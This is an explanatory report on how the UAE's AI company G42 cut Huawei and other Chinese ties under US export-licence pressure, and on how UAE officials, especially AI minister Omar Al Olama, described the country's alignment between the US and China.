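# The UAE's AI ties with the United States and China, and the Huawei question

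## Abu Dhabi's AI bodies, Huawei and the American licences for AI chips

The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates on the Persian Gulf, wants to make the country a world centre for artificial intelligence (AI). That takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the leading ones come from American companies, above all Nvidia. The UAE has also bought a lot of technology from China. Its leading AI company, G42 of Abu Dhabi, ran partly on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group, and during 2023 American officials pressed G42 to cut its Chinese ties. In December of that year, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023).

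### Who makes the decisions

G42 was somewhat closer to the state than Xiao suggested by presenting this as a choice it faced "as a commercial company". Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, is also G42's chairman and controlling shareholder, according to Gordon (2023) in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*. He also chaired two of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, ADQ and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, and is a younger brother of the UAE's president, according to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations*. So American officials who wanted to raise a security problem about G42 with their Emirati counterpart would be raising it with the company's chairman. This helped them, since one man could speak for the state and also change the company's suppliers, but it made it hard to treat G42 as an ordinary private customer.

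G42 (Group 42 Holding) is an AI and cloud computing company founded in 2018. Its subsidiary Core42 runs cloud services and AI infrastructure, including software that keeps customers' data under local control while they use Microsoft's public cloud. MGX is a state-backed company that invests in AI. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council launched it in March 2024 with G42 and Mubadala, another state investor, as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington's *Forging the Future of AI Together* (2024). The embassy quotes Tahnoon, speaking for the council, calling MGX a "national champion". These Abu Dhabi bodies buy the chips, provide the money and sign the deals with companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

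The federal AI Office has a different job. It served the minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, who in 2017 became the world's first AI minister. The government added the digital economy and remote work to his portfolio in July 2020 and made him director general of the Prime Minister's Office in 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*. The UAE Embassy in Washington says he shapes policy and sets strategy, while his office supports research and start-ups under a national AI strategy that runs to 2031. He also represents the country abroad, and people who hear him speak about chips could easily mistake him for the buyer.

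In June 2026 the government merged the AI Office, the UAE Data Office and the digital government section of the telecoms regulator into a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Al Olama chairs the authority, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. It sets standards for data and AI and checks that federal bodies comply with them, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026). These duties do not include procuring chips for G42.

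No public official document appears to give the AI Office a formal part in the decisions about Huawei. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024) credits Al Olama's office and an office of the foreign ministry with jointly drafting the country's international position on AI, but the cabinet approved that text in October 2024, almost a year after G42 had announced its break with Chinese suppliers. The UAE government lists Al Olama and the head of the telecoms regulator as members of the federal AI and Blockchain Council, but their membership doesn't show that the council has a role in choosing telecoms equipment suppliers. When the embassy explains why G42 moved its cloud computing to Microsoft, it calls the move "G42's decision".

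According to the known evidence, Tahnoon, G42 and American officials conducted the negotiations. Al Olama may also have had a say despite the absence of documents, because ministers can advise one another without leaving a public record.

### Three different Huawei questions

American distrust of Huawei rests on the company's alleged relationship with the Chinese state. The United States sanctioned Huawei in 2020, alleging close ties to China's military, as Gordon noted. American officials had also warned allies for years that hiring Huawei for network services would endanger communications and intelligence sharing, according to C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks*. The reasoning is that a company that builds and maintains a network has privileged access to it, because its engineers visit the sites and it writes the software updates. If the Chinese government could compel Huawei to cooperate,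 it might be able to watch traffic or interrupt it. This argument can persuade a security official who has no proof that Huawei has done either in the UAE.

Discussions of "Huawei in the UAE" tend to run together three separate things.

Mobile networks are the oldest of them. Huawei supplies 5G equipment, and the American concern here is surveillance, particularly of American forces and weapons in the UAE. Telecoms operators run these networks, so G42 cannot resolve this concern by changing its own suppliers.

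G42's servers and cloud equipment raise a different worry, that American chips, AI models or data might reach China through a company that used Chinese equipment and had Chinese partners. Export officials call the passing of controlled technology to an unapproved user or country "diversion". A company can remove Huawei servers from its data centre even if phones in the building still connect through Huawei masts.

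Huawei's own AI chips matter here mainly as competition for American ones. Huawei and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek are developing alternatives to American chips, according to a New York Times article described in *China Seeks A.I. Independence, Weakening Trump's Leverage* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A good enough Chinese chip would give the UAE an alternative, and the more credible that alternative is, the less leverage the United States gains by refusing to license its own chips. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley made the general point in The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (November 2024), which warns that the United States may push Gulf countries towards its adversaries' markets if it is too protective of its technology.

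### The earlier dispute over 5G and the F-35

The two governments had already clashed over Huawei once, and that time the UAE pulled out of an arms deal. In January 2021, in the last days of Donald Trump's first term, the UAE finalised an agreement to buy American weapons for an estimated $23 billion. It included up to 50 F-35A stealth fighters at $10.4 billion, 18 MQ-9B drones and about $10 billion of munitions, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington's *Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021). The Biden administration reviewed the sale and announced in April 2021 that it would go ahead, according to The Washington Institute's *Unpacking UAE F-35 Negotiations*.

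The United States then tried to attach security requirements to the F-35 sale to protect the aircraft from Chinese espionage, C4ISRNET reported. Huawei was a concern because the F-35s would have flown from a country whose mobile networks used its equipment. The UAE suspended the talks on 14 December 2021, and an Emirati official cited "sovereignty operational restrictions" (Karam, 2021, *UAE suspends discussions with US on F-35 sale over sovereignty concerns*). Emirati officials objected in particular to American limits on how and where they could use the aircraft, TRT World (2021) reported. The UAE still called the United States its preferred supplier and left open a return to the talks.

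The official explanation did not mention Huawei. At the time, Salem, Hansler and Alkhaldi's CNN report, *UAE suspends multi-billion dollar weapons deal in sign of growing frustration*, presented the suspension as a sign of Emirati irritation with American efforts to limit Chinese technology sales. *Three Broken Teacups*, an article from the US Air Force's university, also lists pressure to roll back ties with China among the causes, along with restrictive conditions on the use of American systems. Huawei was therefore probably one cause of the breakdown, though it is hard to tell how much it contributed. The UAE did without the aircraft and went on working with Huawei.

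### How the licence requirement gave American officials leverage

The UAE was in a weaker position over chips than it had been over fighter jets. An air force can keep flying its existing aircraft for some years, but a company that wants to train and run current AI models needs current chips, which in 2023 meant American designs.

American export law applies to these chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Export Administration Regulations can cover an item made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. A buyer therefore cannot avoid the regulations by shipping the chips directly from an Asian factory to Abu Dhabi.

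The licence requirement comes from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The government announced it on 17 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. An earlier rule, from October 2022, had covered exports of advanced chips to China and Macau. The 2023 rule extended the requirement to countries in three of BIS's lists: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), except for countries that also appear on certain lists of trusted partners. It also extended the foreign direct product rule for these chips to the same countries.

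The requirement applied to the UAE because the country was on the missile technology list until BIS removed it in July 2026 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The requirement therefore covered the whole country and did not depend on any finding about G42 or Huawei. In a filing to American investors on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) named the UAE among the affected countries. The products it listed included the A100 and H100, then its main chips for AI data centres, and any system containing them.

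A narrower requirement may have applied to the UAE some months earlier. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain licences for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, including "some countries in the Middle East". Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries* pointed out that Nvidia did not name the countries, so November is the earliest date that the published rule supports for the UAE.

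BIS said it added the new countries because of diversion to China and Macau. For most buyers outside China, Macau and the embargoed countries, BIS said it would presume approval. It would presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of those places. A Chinese cloud company's branch in Dubai would therefore expect a refusal. G42 has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, so on paper it could expect approval.

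The American government still had leverage despite the presumption of approval, because it could refuse or delay a licence. Nvidia warned investors that it had no assurance the government would grant a licence or act on a request in good time. For a company with data centres to fill, a long delay does about as much damage as a refusal. The Commerce Department granted the licences, and its secretary, Gina Raimondo, was one of the officials leading the talks about G42's Chinese ties.

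Without export licences, the parts of G42's plans that needed new American chips in the UAE would have stalled. G42 wanted to run data centres at home. In October 2023 it had agreed to provide infrastructure capacity for OpenAI's models in the region, on Microsoft data centres, and it was turning to Nvidia to modernise its own systems. It did have some computing power that needed no shipment to the Gulf. It was building a network of AI supercomputers with the American chip company Cerebras, and Xiao said that G42 sent its Arabic data to machines in California for training. The export licence covered the delivery of hardware, but on remote access, where a customer uses chips over a network without holding them, BIS at this stage only asked the public what further rules might be needed for customers developing large AI models through cloud providers.

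Nvidia had much less to lose, so the UAE could not count on the company being desperate for Emirati business. Fortune (2023) reported in November that China and the other places under the controls had brought in about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but that the company expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the decline in sales there.

### The New York Times report of November 2023

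On 27 November 2023, ten days after the rule took effect, the New York Times reported that American officials had privately warned the Emiratis about G42's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. According to the newspaper, Jake Sullivan gave this warning to his Emirati counterpart, Tahnoon, when Tahnoon visited Washington in June 2023. The officials feared that G42 could be a conduit for advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. The Wire China described the same concern.

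Two officials familiar with intelligence reports also told the newspaper of a warning that the genetic data of millions of Americans and others might reach the Chinese government through G42's business relationships. The CIA had written a classified profile of Xiao, who studied in the United States and later gave up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. William Burns, the director of the CIA, and Raimondo took part in further talks in Washington and Abu Dhabi. American officials urged G42 to break with its Chinese partners and raised the possibility of sanctions against it.

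This intelligence reaches the public second-hand, through officials, most of them anonymous, and a newspaper's account of reports that nobody outside government can check. The conclusions of the CIA profile remain secret. The newspaper's account is good evidence that senior American officials were worried and told the Emiratis so, but much weaker evidence that G42 had passed anything to China.

G42 largely confirmed the story about its equipment, though. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, told the New York Times that the company was working with Microsoft to replace its infrastructure and leave behind a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". He said that G42's operations complied fully with regulations. The embassy later said that G42 had decided in 2022 to move its cloud computing to Microsoft, but Al Kaissi dated the talks with Microsoft from the end of that year,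 and in November 2023 he described the replacement as still in progress.

Xiao responded two days after the report, at a conference in Abu Dhabi. He said he had not finished reading it but "did get the gist", and he insisted that G42 kept its partners' data safe. But he conceded, in remarks that Gordon quoted, that once data or models reach a client, "you don't have that type of control anymore". He meant this as a general difficulty of the business, but a similar one worried American export officials, who had to decide whether chips sold to one company in Abu Dhabi would end up serving another in China.

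## What G42 cut, and which Chinese ties remained in the UAE

In December 2023, Peng Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out its purchases of hardware from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data-centre equipment. Confino (2023) summarised the interview for Fortune in *‘We cannot work with both sides’*, a title that suggests a broader promise than he made. He described the phase-out as necessary to keep American partners, for whose sake "we simply cannot do much more" with the Chinese ones. He also thought G42 would lose little in AI by dropping Chinese companies, since "they're not leaders in this domain".

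G42 had other Chinese ties when he said this. It owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and worked with Chinese companies on genetics and data analysis. G42 dealt with its equipment, shares and partnerships at different times, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Removing the Huawei equipment

G42 could stop buying Huawei servers and still use the ones it had. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Xiao had not said what would happen to the existing machines.

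G42 later removed Huawei equipment. Microsoft officials were present while it was taken apart and thrown away, according to L'Orient Today, which cites a January 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal valued the equipment at $150 million, according to Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates*. Equipment from the American company Cisco replaced it, according to a commentary on the Journal's investigation in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026).

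According to the Journal's investigation, Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Sheikh Tahnoon in spring 2023 that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June the Americans gave Tahnoon a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners, and he agreed. Estevez later toured G42's headquarters and came away satisfied, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed*.

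Other officials were not satisfied, so the White House turned to the CIA, which sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover. Gannon collected intelligence on G42 and advised Tahnoon on what the company needed to fix. According to Nasha Niva's summary, when the intelligence contradicted something Xiao had promised, Gannon informally told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared.

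This is mixed evidence about G42. An intelligence service with independent sources was checking its promises, which is more scrutiny than most companies face. But the checks found that G42 had not yet kept some of those promises. Once G42 learned of the findings, it could either correct the problems or hide them better, and nobody outside government can tell which it did. Global Times concluded that the Americans had found only ordinary business dealings and were using national security as a pretext for unfair competition. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but no public evidence shows G42 passing American technology to China.

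Neither G42 nor the American government appears to have published an independent audit, so the public must rely on what Microsoft's staff saw and what officials told reporters. I think the evidence supports well the claim that G42 removed a large amount of Huawei equipment. It likely removed all of it, but this is unproven.

 

### Selling the Chinese shares

G42 held its Chinese shares through 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund it set up in 2022. Its partner was a fund owned by ADQ, which Tahnoon also chaired, according to PE Insights. 42XFund was headquartered in Shanghai, where a former head of strategic investments at the Chinese online retailer JD.com ran the office, EnterpriseAM reported.

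The fund bought its ByteDance stake from existing investors at a price that valued the company at $220 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023). At that price, a $100 million stake is about 0.05% of ByteDance, too little to give G42 any control. In March 2023 the fund also joined a Mubadala-led $300 million funding round for JD Industrials, a part of JD.com.

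The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that 42XFund had divested its Chinese holdings (*Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*). A month earlier, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, had asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42. On 10 February he said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*. He argued that China has no truly private companies, so any investment there helps fund the Communist Party's military and its surveillance of citizens.

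Five months later, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund, and that the fund had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Bloomberg described Lunate as a unit of International Holding Company, which Tahnoon chairs. Royal Group, his private investment firm and G42's parent, owns a majority of that company. A later article, The Circuit's *ADQ chief Mohamed Alsuwaidi steps down to steer Lunate*, instead places Lunate under Chimera Investment, which Tahnoon also controls.

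The February and July reports are hard to reconcile. G42 may have given up its interest in the fund while the fund kept its shares, or the fund may have sold some Chinese holdings and kept others. The public reports do not identify an outside buyer for the ByteDance stake. G42 referred Bloomberg's questions to the fund, which did not reply, and Lunate declined to comment. Bloomberg also found it unclear what G42 had promised the Biden administration, in their confidential agreement, to do with its Chinese assets.

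If Lunate took over the Chinese shares, the divestment removed them from G42's accounts, but Tahnoon would keep a financial interest in Chinese technology companies while chairing the company that wanted American chips. The change may still have had some value, because it separated the company that would receive the chips from the one that managed Chinese investments. It would not address Gallagher's objection to Emirati money in China.

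### Partnerships and the "since 2022" claim

G42's partnerships with Chinese companies are harder to trace than its servers or shares. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it agreed with BGI, a genomics company, to create one of the world's largest testing centres. Its data-analysis subsidiary, Presight, agreed to work with the Singapore arm of Tongdun Technology on AI for governments and businesses. Presight did so before listing on the Abu Dhabi stock market in March 2023, according to The Wire China.

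G42 does not appear to have published a list of the partnerships it ended. In its *Statement on the New York Times article and the letter* of 11 January 2024, the company denied the allegations about its links to the Chinese government and military, but acknowledged that its partners had included some Chinese companies. It said that its strategy in advanced technologies since 2022 had been to align with American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies".

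G42's actions make that date difficult to accept. In 2022 it launched a fund headquartered in Shanghai. The fund bought ByteDance shares in the months before March 2023 and invested in JD Industrials that March. G42 announced the Huawei phase-out only in December 2023, and the reported sale of its Chinese holdings followed in February 2024.

G42 could defend a narrower reading. The company might not count a minority shareholding, which is a financial investment, as engagement "in the field of advanced technologies", and a strategy adopted in 2022 could take two years to carry out. Accounts differ on when the planning began. The G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi dated the talks with Microsoft from the end of 2022, but AGSI's *AI, Advanced Technology the Focus of Tahnoun Visit*, an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, says that G42 began discussing the removal of Chinese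 technology with Microsoft in late 2023. Even if Al Kaissi's date is right, a company planning to leave its Chinese suppliers is still engaging with them. The evidence suggests that planning began in 2022 at the earliest and that much of the separation happened in late 2023 and 2024.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurances

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Microsoft, 2024).

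G42 and Microsoft also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

Under the agreement, Microsoft and G42 each give security assurances to their own government, according to AGSI's analysis. G42 must remove Chinese technology from its systems and follow "know your customer" rules, which require a supplier to check who is using its services. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in the United Kingdom, and AGSI says these might extend to seizing G42's assets in several countries. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how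 G42 used the technology, according to The Next Web.

Xiao's promise in December had carried no such penalty. The arrangement's weakness is that it relies on Microsoft to police a company it has invested in and sells cloud services to, so Microsoft would have commercial reasons to settle a problem quietly. But it also had a strong reason to prevent one, because the deal needed the Commerce Department's approval and Microsoft could have lost its own permission to send chips to the UAE after a scandal.

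Microsoft's announcement mentions neither China nor Huawei, but in June 2024 White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the effort to offer Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development" (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). He said that Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where the United States has a strong military or economic presence. On this argument, the deal was useful even to officials who doubted G42, because an American company would run systems that Huawei might otherwise have supplied. In July, Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials remained sceptical that G42 would separate from China entirely.

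### Chinese technology that G42's decision did not cover

The UAE's telecoms operators and other businesses choose their own suppliers, and G42's promises do not stop them from renting computing power from a Chinese cloud provider. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres and supplied telecoms networks across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Existing Chinese infrastructure was still operating in June 2026, even as some of the region's AI companies turned to American partners. Huawei's exact share of the Emirati networks is harder to establish.

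Huawei has also tried to sell its AI chips in the UAE, apparently without success. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), that Huawei had approached potential customers there and in Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It offered its older Ascend 910B chips, in the low thousands, and remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a more advanced system. To use CloudMatrix, an Emirati customer would have had to send its work to data centres in China.

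According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, these efforts had produced no final deals, and potential Emirati customers, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, had shown no interest. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had recently agreed to buy well over a million chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. American officials and Huawei estimated that the Ascend chips were at least a generation behind Nvidia's. The Commerce Department had also warned that using Ascend chips without approval might bring penalties.

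American officials disagreed about what Huawei's offers meant. Some wanted to approve American exports quickly, before Huawei could win customers and ship larger quantities. Others thought the United States could take its time and insist on stronger security conditions, because Huawei had offered only a few thousand older chips.

Chinese AI models are harder for the United States to restrict than Chinese hardware, because developers can download an "open-weight" model and run or modify it on their own computers without buying equipment from the company that made it. In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a system for mathematical and other reasoning (MBZUAI, 2025). Its developers built it on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba (*K2-Think*, 2025). They trained the model further on long chains of reasoning and gave it extra computation when it answered questions.

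Twenty-one months after Xiao dismissed Chinese companies as "not leaders" in AI, G42 put its name to a system that depended on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. This did not necessarily break any promise to Washington, since downloading Qwen requires no partnership with Alibaba and running it on a local machine does not in itself send data to China. But the system's use of Qwen shows that G42 still found Chinese technology useful after removing the Huawei servers.

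That dependence ended in January 2026, when the university, G42 and Cerebras released K2 Think V2, which uses the university's own base model, according to MBZUAI (2026). The announcement called the system "fully sovereign".

Chinese companies are still looking for business in the UAE. The robotics company LinkerBot was exploring partnerships there in October 2026, according to Essaid (2026), in *Chinese companies seek Gulf partnerships as physical AI takes shape*.

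## How AI minister Omar Al Olama has described the UAE's position

Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, has no known formal role in choosing G42's suppliers, but foreign journalists have asked him about China several times. In 2024 he told them that the UAE would align with the United States on AI. He has also argued against excluding anyone from international talks about AI. Commentators have called the UAE's position neutral or balanced, but Al Olama does not appear to have used either word for it.

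### His interviews in 2024

In February 2024 Al Olama shared a stage in Dubai with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, a week after newspapers reported that G42 had sold its Chinese shares. Huang said the UAE was "able to work with everyone", according to Cabral's article *Why the UAE must perform a diplomatic balancing act*. He was also urging the country to invest more in AI, which would be good for Nvidia. Two academics told Cabral that the UAE was skilled at balancing its relations and could "hedge between the two superpowers". The article does not quote Al Olama on the subject.

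At an event held on 19 April by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Al Olama compared Microsoft's investment in G42 to a "marriage", according to the council's summary. Microsoft had announced the investment that Monday. He reasoned that a company of Microsoft's size, with the American government behind it, would not invest unless it was sure that G42 shared its culture and its "moral, strategic grounds". His argument relies on Microsoft's judgement, but Microsoft also had commercial reasons to invest.

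Steven Overly hosted the conversation and later released it as a POLITICO Tech podcast episode, *One-on-one with the UAE's AI minister* (2024). When they discussed whether the deal meant siding with the United States over China, Al Olama "didn't embrace the idea", according to the summary. He said "any party being excluded from a global conversation is negative", because AI could go wrong. He pointed to the Cold War, when adversaries talked to each other about what they should and should not do with nuclear weapons.

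The discussion was about whose technology the UAE would use, but Al Olama talked about who should take part in negotiations. In the Cold War comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons without buying them from each other. Similarly, Al Olama could want China in the talks and still want G42 to buy only American chips.

On 21 May, Al Olama told Reuters that the UAE and the United States were strategic partners and would make more joint investments in AI (Maccioni, 2024, *Exclusive-UAE, US to see more AI partnerships, minister tells Reuters*).

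Al Olama was more direct on 11 June, when the news agency AFP asked him at an industry event in Dubai about the UAE's dealings with Chinese AI companies. "I think we need to be selective of who we work with," he said (Harris, 2024, *'Selective' UAE courting US, not China, on AI*). He added that "there is going to be complete alignment between the UAE and the US" on AI. AFP's opening sentence described this alignment in the present tense, but Al Olama was predicting it.

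He also expected the two governments to discuss which dealings with "other players around the world" the Americans were comfortable with. In this he accepted that Washington would have some say in the UAE's relations with third countries, which goes further than preferring American suppliers. He said partners for a semiconductor industry could come from anywhere, but he named only Europe and the US.

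Al Olama had a practical reason to reassure Washington, since the United States was reportedly slowing exports of AI chips to the region. When AFP asked him about those reports, he said the UAE "would love to not be put in a bucket with other countries". His remarks are good evidence of what the UAE wanted Washington to hear, but a somewhat less reliable guide to how it would respond to a better offer from a Chinese supplier.

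Al Olama also said in a mid-2024 video interview with CNN that American officials openly tell other countries that "on this technology specifically you need to choose sides" (Gunia, in *Oil-rich Abu Dhabi wants to be an AI leader*). He didn't object to this American policy. He said the UAE wanted to be at the frontier, so it worked with the partners it found there and would "play by the rules that are set by the market leaders".

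CNN also raised some American politicians' worry that China might spy on American technology in the UAE. "I really don't think that there is any risk," Al Olama said, pointing to the amount of advanced American technology already in the country. He added that he was speaking personally, not as a government official, so the remark should not count as an official assurance. His argument is also weak, because the presence of American technology does not show that nobody has spied on it.

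### DeepSeek and the Geneva speech

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that anyone could download and that had apparently cost far less to build than its American rivals. *What DeepSeek did is what Toyota did to the automotive industry* (Al Khawaldeh, 2025) reports that Al Olama discussed the model on 4 February at a summit in Abu Dhabi. He questioned the claims about its cost but found parts of the work "extremely useful". He thought the model mattered mainly "because it's open source", and suspected that DeepSeek might be giving it away to win market share. He said it would be a "short-lived celebration" if later models were closed.

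Other governments were much warier. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on the same day, and Estonia's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, said "simply no" to using it. Al Olama's reported comments dealt with the model's cost, methods and openness. He did not treat its Chinese origin as a reason to avoid it, but he also did not say that the Emirati government should use it. Later that month he interviewed Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, on stage in Dubai, according to The Circuit's *UAE pushes artificial intelligence use in all government agencies*.

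Al Olama spoke at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The National reported that he said AI must be accessible to "the many" to keep it from becoming tyrannical, and that its infrastructure must be spread throughout the world. He also wanted an independent judiciary to help institutions such as the UN shape the technology's future. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*, he argued that people should judge AI by who benefits from it. Neither article reports him mentioning China or Huawei.

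Al Olama does not appear to have commented publicly on Huawei or on American chip licences in 2025 or 2026. His clearest statements about choosing partners therefore date from mid-2024.

### Does "technological neutrality" fit?

The phrase could mean that a country buys AI technology from American or Chinese companies according to price and quality. It could also mean that the country stays on good terms and trades with both the United States and China, regardless of whose AI technology it buys. Or it could mean that the country wants both of them involved when governments negotiate rules for AI.

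Al Olama's statements suggest that the UAE does not treat American and Chinese AI suppliers alike. He foresees "complete alignment" with the United States and expects to discuss the UAE's other partnerships with it. His praise for DeepSeek complicates this only a little, since the UAE can use an open model without a partnership, as G42 had done with Alibaba's Qwen.

Al Olama has said little about diplomacy and trade. The words "on this technology specifically" can reasonably be read to mean that the American demand covers certain technologies and leaves the UAE free to trade with China in other goods, but they are weak evidence that he holds a doctrine on the matter.

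His statements on global governance are the most consistent. At Davos in January 2024 he said that countries could not regulate AI in silos, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. He said something similar at the Atlantic Council that April and in Geneva two years later. The UAE Government's *UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which his office helped to draft, is the closest thing to an official doctrine. It sets guidelines for the country's position on AI abroad and supports the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement whose aims include narrowing the digital divide.

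Al Olama wants every country to take part in the talks, but this position is not quite neutral, because the UAE could still side with the United States once the talks begin.

### What other Emirati officials have said

The word "neutral" comes from an article about a different minister, Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, the investment minister, who spoke at a Fortune conference in Malaysia on 28 May 2025. Schwartz (2025), in *'Boil the ocean' vs. 'fry the fish'*, described the UAE as "taking a neutral position between the two global superpowers", but did not quote Alsuwaidi saying this. Alsuwaidi talked about getting "the best deals" for investors and about building data centres in poorer countries. He said the United States and China could try to "boil the ocean", while small countries had to "fry the fish", by which he meant applying AI to particular tasks such as issuing passports. He did not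 feel that the superpowers were leaving the UAE out.

On the same day, the UAE's ambassador in Washington promoted a much less neutral arrangement. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would involve G42, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies, in coordination with the American government.

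The UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, had made a state visit to Beijing a year earlier, on 30 and 31 May 2024. According to *Xi holds talks with UAE president* (2024), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for more cooperation in high-tech fields including AI. In that account, Sheikh Mohamed named fields including energy, education, and "science and technology", but not AI. The Emirati account, *UAE, China Presidents meet in Beijing to discuss longstanding strategic ties* (2024), on the UAE President's website, does not mention AI.

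The two governments announced 19 agreements during the visit, according to *Presidents of UAE and China witness exchange of MoUs, agreements* (2024). The agreements covered subjects from nuclear energy to the quarantine of edible aquatic animals, but none named AI. The governments did not mention AI in their joint statement either, although they promised to cooperate on the digital economy, open-source projects, and "technology and innovation" (WAM's *United Arab Emirates, People's Republic of China issue joint statement* (2024)). They also set a goal of $200 billion in annual trade by 2030 and praised a 2023 joint air force exercise.

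Al Olama gave his "complete alignment" interview less than two weeks after this visit. When the UAE president went to Washington in September 2024, the two governments did produce a document specifically about AI. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, and Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, endorsed it at the White House, according to *UAE President welcomes framework promoting AI cooperation with US* (2024) on the UAE President's website.

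Emirati officials used stronger language in 2026. The UAE had joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI and its supply chains, in January. On 8 May Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and said "We are not hedging" (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). In the same speech he approvingly quoted a report that ranked the UAE's AI plans among the most ambitious in emerging economies. The report was apparently the Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* (2026), which also describes the UAE as pursuing a "balancing strategy" between the United States and China and warns that the strategy has created uncertainty about supply chains and political trust.

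The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington that June. Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state, led the UAE delegation, which included G42, Core42, MGX and the telecoms regulator. In *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the country a "trusted global partner" in AI. The ministry did not name Al Olama among the delegates. The embassy's commercial attaché repeated the ambassador's "all in" but applied it only to AI (Almheiri, 2026, *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*). In October Al Otaiba called the partnership with the United States "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*).

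### One policy or different messages?

All of this could reflect a single policy in which the UAE relies on American companies for advanced AI, trades with China in most other things and wants everybody in the talks about rules. The best evidence is that the president seems to have avoided mentioning AI in Beijing when Xi proposed cooperation on it. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, would have had every reason to report an enthusiastic reply, but it reported only the vaguer "science and technology". Al Olama's emphasis on a specific technology and the attaché's careful wording also fit this policy.

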